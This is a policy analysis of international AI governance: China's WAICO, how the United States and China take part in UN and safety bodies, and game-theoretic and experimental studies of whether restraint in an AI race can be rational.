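In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, based in Shanghai. Drawing on the Chinese text, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) lists the plan's stated principles as benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. WAICO is meant to be a standing body that pursues these aims and those of a declaration China issued in 2023.

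Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by mid-August there were 38 signatories. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first signatory to ratify it, and WAICO was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

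According to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority", 2026), which draws on the text published in Russia, the agreement limits the organisation to civilian uses of AI. It gives each member one vote in a council, which should decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, 26 of them could overrule China.

So far, WAICO's services matter more than its powers. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list three areas of work: training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role and its development goals. None of these involves inspecting or limiting anyone's models. Sun and Zhou also relay an assurance that joining will not affect members' dealings with other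 countries or unnecessarily constrain their AI development. This makes WAICO easy to join, but it also means the organisation does not yet address the dangers that Sheehan or Hendrycks worry about.

### Where WAICO fits

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO with fourteen other AI governance bodies and agreements. They finished their draft in June 2026, before the signing, so they scored WAICO on its proposed design. They asked who may join each body, how much working machinery it has, and what it emphasises. For the last question they scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles and combined five of the scores:

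orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. A body gets one machinery point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows eight of the fifteen bodies.

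| Body or agreement | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 declaration | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
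| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a position no existing organisation holds, because it would be open to every state, apply no test of political values and put development first. The scores support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1, not 0. UNESCO scores +1, only half a point below China's 2023 declaration. Half a point is the smallest step on the scale, so judging one principle differently could close the gap. The researchers publish their data, but they did not test whether other people would give the same scores.

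Their finding about development is better supported. They rate how much each body focuses on closing the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without, on a scale from 0 to 2. Of the eight Western and like-minded bodies, six score 0 and none scores 2. Countries that want computers, training and models have had little to gain from these bodies, whatever China's motives for offering an alternative.

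Events since June have partly borne out the paper's predictions. Guey and colleagues expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies, and most of the members named above fit that description. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values, although Brazil belongs to both. The signed agreement would raise WAICO's score for machinery from 1 to about 3, since it now has voting rules and a list of members as well as a charter.

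### Public good or bid for influence

China may be engaging in what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build a rival body to contest their rules, instead of working only inside them. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described the practice in 2014, and Guey and colleagues think it is the concept that best fits WAICO.

China did something similar when it opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, after years of complaints that the World Bank gave it too few votes. The United States objected when Britain joined, but the new bank has since financed many projects with the World Bank, which shows that a rival institution can become a partner. The precedent is only mildly encouraging, because banks can share the cost of a road more easily than governments can share authority over AI.

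Beijing presents WAICO as a public good. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as a step towards fair governance for everyone, and quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who said at the opening conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Praise from a state agency is unsurprising, but the argument for broad governance holds without it, because nearly all countries will live with the effects of frontier models that only a few can train. President Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which could give engineers useful skills, such as how to build a crop-disease detector.

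The other reading is that China is using WAICO to gain influence. China Economic Review calls the organisation a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. China proposed it, hosts it and is the only member with models near the frontier. A ministry whose staff train on Chinese models may later buy Chinese equipment and adopt Chinese technical standards, and its diplomats may become more willing to support Chinese positions elsewhere. This could happen without any WAICO rule requiring it. Sytnik, who sits on an expert council on Russia and the BRICS countries, leaves open whether WAICO will give the global South technological weight to match its numbers or just widen China's sphere of influence.

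Both readings are probably right, since providing a useful service is one of the better ways to win influence. The United States also openly seeks to spread its AI abroad. WAICO's next actions should show which aim prevails when the two conflict. For example, it could help a member adopt a model from India or France instead of a Chinese one, or its council could outvote Beijing on something Beijing cares about. The budget will also matter, because equal votes mean less if one member pays for nearly everything.

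The paper's most useful description of WAICO for understanding relations between Washington and Beijing is that it may be "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to wider forums. If so, WAICO could make those forums livelier, but the two main rivals would still have to bargain elsewhere.

### Where both powers sit

Few of the other institutions have the full support of both governments. The UN General Assembly created two of the institutions in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. China supports both, and Guey and colleagues note that Chinese statements treat the UN as the main venue for global rules.

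In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two American and two Chinese experts nonetheless sit on the panel, so specialists from the two countries can work together there without the US government's approval.

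The International AI Safety Report has had similar trouble. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads more than 100 experts in reviewing what is known about AI's capabilities and risks. The United States and China both had representatives on the advisory panel for the first edition, in January 2025. China also backed the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States did not.

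China is the power absent from the network of national AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024 with Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and five others. In December 2025 the members gave the network a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. They have tested models together, which is more practical work than the UN bodies do. This testing is also closer to the knowledge that RAND and Bucknall's group would be careful about sharing with a rival, so China's absence is partly a result of the network's purpose.

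| Institution | Main work | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence | Voted against its membership, but has two experts on it | Supports it and has two experts on it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among governments | Rejects central UN control of AI | Supports it |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews research on risks | Took part in the first edition, did not back the second | Backed both |
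| Safety-institute network | Methods for testing models | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| WAICO | Training and access to AI | Outside | Founder and host |

This leaves China taking part in reviewing the evidence, from which the United States has stepped back, and the United States taking part in joint testing without China. Neither arrangement gives the two governments a regular place to discuss the same test results, though their direct talks might.

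### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring both governments into one agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the government says it will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

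The G20 is a sensible forum because both powers belong to it, and because disclosure and independent checks would require more of governments and companies than its existing AI principles do. But either power could use the consensus rule to weaken the text until it required nothing new, and Washington boycotted the 2025 summit. Washington also voted against a panel of scientists, so it is unlikely to welcome independent checks on its companies.

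Britain has only some of the qualities Tran looks for in a broker. Its AI Security Institute tests the most advanced American models, which gives it technical standing that few governments can match. But Britain is also a close American ally, so Beijing may doubt its neutrality. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). That order protects British firms from facing strict rules alone, but Britain will be asking others to accept commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

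### Many forums or one

These bodies form a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge of the others. Guey and colleagues build on a 2025 survey by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, who counted more than a hundred institutions in the field and found most of the activity concentrated in Europe and a weak division of labour.

Critics object that having so many forums lets a state choose the one with the weakest rules. A government that dislikes independent audits can join a body that does not require them and still claim to support global governance. WAICO is an obvious choice for such a government because it promises to avoid unnecessary constraints. So far, though, there is little sign that it has drawn countries away from stricter rules, because most of its known members had not accepted any.

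How much harm a weak forum does depends on the subject. Doctors whom one organisation trains to use AI are no worse off if another organisation sets no standards for such training. A limit on dangerous models is different, because a single capable country outside it can make the limit ineffective for everyone. Few countries can build frontier models, so the success of such a limit depends much more on whether the United States and China both accept it in some forum than on how many forums there are.

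The usual reply is that overlapping bodies can try different methods, and if one fails, the others can carry on. Guey and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, who found that fragmentation has drawbacks but that competing forums can also experiment and adapt. The claim about experimentation has some support here, since the safety institutes can test models without waiting for 193 governments to agree. The UN can also hear from countries that the institutes leave out.

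Both survival and AIxGEO's "distributed resilience" depend on whether the forums fail for different reasons. Suppose three forums each have a 30 percent chance of collapsing over ten years. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three collapse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. If the same quarrel would bring down all three, the chance is 30 percent, and adding a fourth forum exposed to that quarrel would not lower it. The recent record lies between these cases. Both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report lost American support because of the change of government in Washington in January 2025, which points to a common cause, but both carried on.

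The panel and the safety report continued without the backing of the United States, which has the most advanced models, so they did not keep the two rivals cooperating. But their staff, working methods and seats remained in place. A later American government could support the panel again, or send an adviser to the next edition of the report, without first negotiating a new institution.

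## Can restraint be rational in an AI race?

None of the institutions in the last section can compel the United States or China to hold back, so restraint will last only if each government expects to gain from it. The main positions disagree about when they would. Sheehan thinks self-interest is enough for safety measures that cause little delay, while those who want to secure a lead first think self-interest favours racing until someone can punish a country for it. Formal models can show what each side has to believe for its advice to make sense, but they cannot settle which side is right.

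### Refusing a bargain that benefits both

Suppose a state values a bargain at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain. The state cares only about its own gain if *k* is 0, while if *k* is 1, each unit its rival gains cancels out one unit of its own.

An agreement to pool data on AI failures might be worth 4 to the United States and 10 to China, so both countries would be better off with it. But if the United States counts each unit of China's gain as a loss of 0.5 to itself (*k* = 0.5), it values the agreement at 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1 and refuses.

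| *k* | US value of the agreement | US gain needed before it accepts, if China gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | More than 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | More than 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | More than 5 |
| 0.8 | −4 | More than 8 |
| 1 | −6 | More than 10 |

If China has the same *k*, both sides accept a bargain only when the smaller gain is more than *k* times the larger. When *k* is 1, they can't agree on any bargain, because each would have to gain more than the other.

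When *k* is below 1, the obstacle is how the gains are divided. If China can transfer 2 of its 10 to the United States, the United States gains 6 and China gains 8. At a *k* of 0.5, the agreement is then worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China, so both accept. Money and chips are easy to divide, but knowledge is harder. An agreement that prevents a disaster costing each country 10 needs no payment, because at the same *k* it is worth 5 to each. Relative gains are therefore a small obstacle when a disaster would hurt both countries equally, and a larger one when one country would learn more than the other, which is the worry about capability leakage.

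The same calculation shows how strong rivalry can get before restraint fails in a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the earlier table, joint restraint is worth 3 − 3*k* and racing alone is worth 2, so restraint can last only while *k* is below one-third. If each state's payoff from joint restraint were 10 instead of 3, the limit would be 0.8.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) similarly found, in more general terms, that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors. With more competitors, a state that turns down a rival's offer may see a third state accept it. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him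 avoid the argument he was supposed to answer. Snidal replied with a proof that his result about the number of states does not need those assumptions. On either view, cooperation on AI is hard because only two countries are building the most advanced systems.

It is also unclear whether *k* is a fixed trait of a government. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) criticises earlier work for tracing the dispute to different assumptions about what states want, and argues that states' concern for relative gains depends on the situation they face. That seems right for AI, since a government has more reason to worry about a rival's gain if the rival could soon turn that gain into a weapon.

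### Two earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

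A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The table shows the probability of disaster when no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, calculated from the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
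|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, enmity and extra rivals raise the danger, and, more surprisingly, information usually does too. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, but it has less reason to do so if it doesn't know how strong any team is, including itself. This weakens the case for Washington and Beijing sharing more information. However, the teams in the model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a rival's caution or punish its haste.

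*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to a race between two states. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but not certain to, and the size of its advantage depends on how decisive the race is. A state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6 and 99 percent at 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

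Luck also changes the result about information. In their main illustration, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer on balance, because learning that one state is far ahead calms both, and this outweighs the harm of learning that the two are close. The paper also considers races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, as could happen with AI. States then invest less in safety, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

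Their historical evidence is less convincing than the model. They argue that the United States built long-range missiles hastily in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by their own figures, most of the build-up came after the United States learned that it was ahead. It had about 40 such missiles in 1961, when it discovered that the Soviets had 4, and over 1,000 by 1965.

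Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) bears on Aschenbrenner's hope that a rival who is clearly losing will accept terms. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind has little capability, that country holds off from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as a wider gap lowering the risk when hostility is low but raising it when hostility is high. A long American lead might therefore make a rival more cautious if it could accept second place, but more willing to take risks if it could not.

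### Racing and pacing

In all but the last of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers who can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, which is closer to a real race. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the frontier is above the level of safety, and only then, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

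The example below uses the simplest version of the model, in which the danger is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh also allow the danger to grow with that distance. Their α, β and λ are *a*, *b* and *L* here.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed at which safety advances | 0.5 |
| *a* | Rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit | 0.3 |
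| *b* | Rate at which its rival's capability lowers its profit | 0.1 |
| *r* | Discount rate, or how quickly future profit loses value to the firm | 0.3 |
| *L* | Hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives while the leader is ahead of safety | 0.05, 0.12 or 0.2 |

Because *a* is larger than *b*, both firms profit when they advance together. The discount rate must be larger than *a* − *b*, or the value of future profits would be infinite.

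"Racing" means that both firms always go at full speed. "Pacing" means that two firms that are level go at full speed until they reach the edge of safety, then advance only as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the other hurries to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the edge of safety, and measure every payoff in units of today's profit. If both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate *a* − *b*, loses value at the rate *r*, and lasts only until a disaster, which arrives at the rate *L*. Adding up all future profit gives:

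joint racing = 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *L*)

If both pace, profit grows only *g* times as fast, but there is no danger:

joint pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

Pacing is therefore worth more than racing when *L* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). That product is the growth in profit that each firm gives up when both slow down, and *L* is the hazard they avoid. In the example, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.67 and pacing is worth 5. At 0.2, racing is worth only 3.33, while pacing is still worth 5.

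This comparison assumes that both firms do the same thing, so it does not by itself prove that either outcome is an equilibrium. An outcome is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

A firm that abandons pacing and races sets the frontier, so the danger is the same as if both firms were racing. Its rival cannot get ahead of it, so it gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever the rival does. If racing together has a higher payoff than pacing together, pacing will therefore collapse. A threat to retaliate would not prevent this, because the only punishment available is a race that both firms prefer to pacing.

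If two firms are level and one slows down while the other races, safety doesn't improve, because the rival becomes the frontier. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger alone. By slowing to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth, which is more than it would lose if both firms slowed, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. If its lead lasted forever, slowing alone would be worth 1 / (*r* + *b* − *ga*), or 4 in the example. But the rival will catch up and the race will resume, so the value of slowing alone lies between 4 and the racing payoff. Slowing alone is better than racing only if racing is worth less than 4, which happens when *L* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.15.

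These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

| Hazard *L* | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone, if its lead lasted | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | 4 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 4.55 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 5 | 4 | Only pacing |

### Why the middle region turns on expectations

At a hazard of 0.12, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but each should race if it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt, and neither the technology nor the profits determine which outcome follows. The loss from slowing down alone can be quite small and still be enough to make a firm race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once.

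In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that governments overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The last point is strongest in the middle region, where a rival's expectations can change its behaviour. If the hazard is low enough, the rival would race anyway.

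When the hazard is low, the race is also not a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.05, two firms that race are each better off than if both had paced. Racing might still be worse for the people a disaster would harm, but the firms do not count those losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that harm.

The middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)*b*, so it grows with the harm that each side's progress does to the other. In the first calculation, fear of a rival's gains made bargains harder to reach, but here those gains come from the rival's progress, which an agreement to slow down limits. Hostile powers therefore have a reason to want limits on each other that friendly ones lack, provided that each can see whether the other is complying.

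Faster safety work also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Both sides benefit from this, which is a good argument for Sheehan's parallel safety work. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance between the frontier and safety, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

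An agreement that is rational today may stop being rational if the parties wait too long to make it. Suppose two evenly matched firms have already moved ahead of safety and consider pausing until it catches up. During the pause, their existing systems remain dangerous and their profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.12, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 0.45 units of time. At 0.2, the limit is about 1.6. If the pause would have to last longer, the firms do better to keep racing, even though they would have kept pace with safety if they had started at its edge.

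The leading firm must also be willing to give up its lead, because pacing means letting the follower catch up. Plan A would require the same of the United States. Preserving a U.S. lead while China accepts limits would be a different bargain, and this model provides little support for it.

### Hidden capabilities and distrust

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers have stronger models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability.

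The firms can try to sustain joint pacing with a simple rule, under which each paces as long as the other appears to be pacing and races forever once the other appears to have stopped. But a firm that accelerates in secret can build a lead during the lag before its rival finds out. It keeps that lead after the rival responds, and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. If the lag is long enough, a firm does better by cheating even though both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, so secrecy brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

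The table applies their formula to the example and gives the longest lag at which pacing can still be an equilibrium.

| Hazard *L* | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None, since firms prefer to race anyway |
| 0.105 | 0.5 units of time |
| 0.12 | 2.4 units of time |
| 0.14 | 7.5 units of time |
| 0.2 | Any length |

Small differences in the hazard greatly change how quickly firms must detect cheating to sustain restraint. Detection must be very fast when the danger only just justifies restraint, but its speed hardly matters when the danger is great. Even then, restraint is not guaranteed, because all firms racing can also be an equilibrium, however long detection takes.

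Armstrong's group found that knowing more about rivals could be dangerous, whereas in the later model it makes restraint possible. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a team in the earlier model learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, while a firm in the later one can watch its rival and respond. Governments that want to share information should perhaps focus less on revealing exactly how good their models are and more on showing that they have not sped up, although the two are hard to separate in practice.

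Even prompt detection has a drawback when the parties distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, and trust is the probability that the rival is rational instead. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster is certain. When it is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop.

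At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in detection can make an early stop less stable. If each firm will soon learn whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to go first. The early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough, so a weak monitoring system might be worse than none for a time.

Sheehan and Wagman both argue that the United States and China can cooperate without trust. These models support this claim if trust means goodwill, but each side must still believe that the other understands the danger and will act in its own interest to avoid it. Sheehan hopes to build roughly this confidence through technical talks, so such talks might do more than their modest agenda suggests.

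### From two firms to two states

Fudenberg and Koh treat their players as profit-seeking firms and suggest only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Several differences between firms and states matter here, and their effects are mixed.

A government has more to lose from a disaster than a company, which can lose only its future profits. This should make states more willing to hold back. But a government may also fear that losing the race would leave it permanently subordinate to its rival. In the model, no one can win the race for good. A lead raises the leader's profits and lowers the follower's, but the follower can always try to catch up. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will settle the contest permanently will think the model leaves out the main reason to race.

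*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closer to that case. In its model, countries choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the winner's advantage can range from nothing to everything. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Even a government certain of winning should race only if 85 percent of the prize is worth more than 15 percent of the loss from a catastrophe, which means the prize must be worth at least about 18 percent of that loss. Leaders will rarely find such a prize if they think a catastrophe would mean extinction, but easily could if they think it would mean a bad year for the economy.

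Disagreement about the risk is probably the most serious difficulty. Both firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it. If American officials instead put *L* at 0.05 and Chinese officials put it at 0.2, the Americans would expect at least 6.67 from racing whatever China does, compared with 5 from pacing, so they would race. China's greater caution could not prevent this, and perfect inspections would not help, because the Americans would not want to keep the agreement. Officials within each government may also disagree, and an election can replace a government that fears the risk with one that does not.

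In the model, the firms also know exactly where the limit of safe development lies, and that limit advances without any investment in safety research. No government can locate the limit that precisely, and safety research needs money, chips and skilled people that could otherwise go towards capability. The model leaves out the possibility that a state might keep to the agreed speed but cheat by neglecting its share of the safety work.

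Finally, the model has only two players. In practice, a national government that wants to slow down has to restrain several companies that are also racing one another, and a third country could overtake the two rivals while they wait. Adding players raised the risk in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues examined. But few companies or countries are close enough to the frontier to take advantage of a short pause.

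### Experiments and war games

These models assume the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

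Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Unsafe play was therefore slightly better for both in the low-risk group and much worse in the others.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of each player's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Players facing a maximum risk of 10 percent did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. People seem to have distinguished small risks from large ones but responded little to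 differences between large ones.

In analyses the researchers had not planned, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high in the round after an opponent had chosen it. This fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. It also gives some support to the claim that racing provokes racing, though the researchers warn that such associations do not establish cause and effect.

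The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in just one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment does not establish that fear of falling behind drives unsafe development, though it may well do so.

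The study also does not show that competition makes people careless, since every participant had a rival and there was no group without one for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. With the dangers that most concern governments, one side's carelessness harms both, which would give each a stronger reason to restrain the other. The participants also played for small stakes and were not officials answerable to a legislature or an army. Of those analysed, 44 percent were from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland.

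Researchers have also used language models as players, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared seven model versions with published human data in races of two to five players. Some models recited the rules well but tracked the state of the game poorly or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Changing the format of the rules could also change the models' choices. These choices are therefore poor evidence of how a government would behave, at least until researchers have checked that the models can follow the game.

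The war game Intelligence Rising lets players explore possible futures for AI with few limits on what they may try. This freedom helps players discover moves that a formal model would leave out, but it also makes the results hard to compare, because each group's game unfolds differently. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on the experience of the game's facilitators, describes wide differences in how people expect advanced AI to develop. After running the game, the facilitators "oscillate between pessimism and optimism" about humanity's future.

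## What the United States and China have agreed while competing

Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed that AI could be very dangerous, that people should stay in control of it, and that each government should tell the other about serious accidents. They have not agreed to anything that would slow either country down. These talks are better evidence of what rivals might accept than models and experiments are, although most of the commitments are too new to have been seriously tested.

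| Meeting | What the two governments accepted | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could do catastrophic harm, and countries should work together on the risks | Joint declaration with other countries |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching accounts from both |
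| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | Separate accounts that differ in meaning |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate texts, nearly identical |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | An American official's account |

### Before 2026

Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised further cooperation, but the declaration did not require any of them to change what they were doing.

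In May 2024 officials from the two governments met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on the technology. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office.

The statement on nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi made in Lima that November, is more specific. Presumably neither leader wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by agreeing. But both governments included the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting, which they have not both done for the broader military understanding of 2026.

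### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by this phrase. Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". It lets both leaders claim success, but it could cause trouble if they ever have to settle what they promised.

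Assessments of the summit differed mostly in tone, and they can all be true, because a summit can open a channel for talks without changing what either side wants. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and saw promising long-term prospects for cooperation. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new consultation channels would achieve. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in strategic competition.

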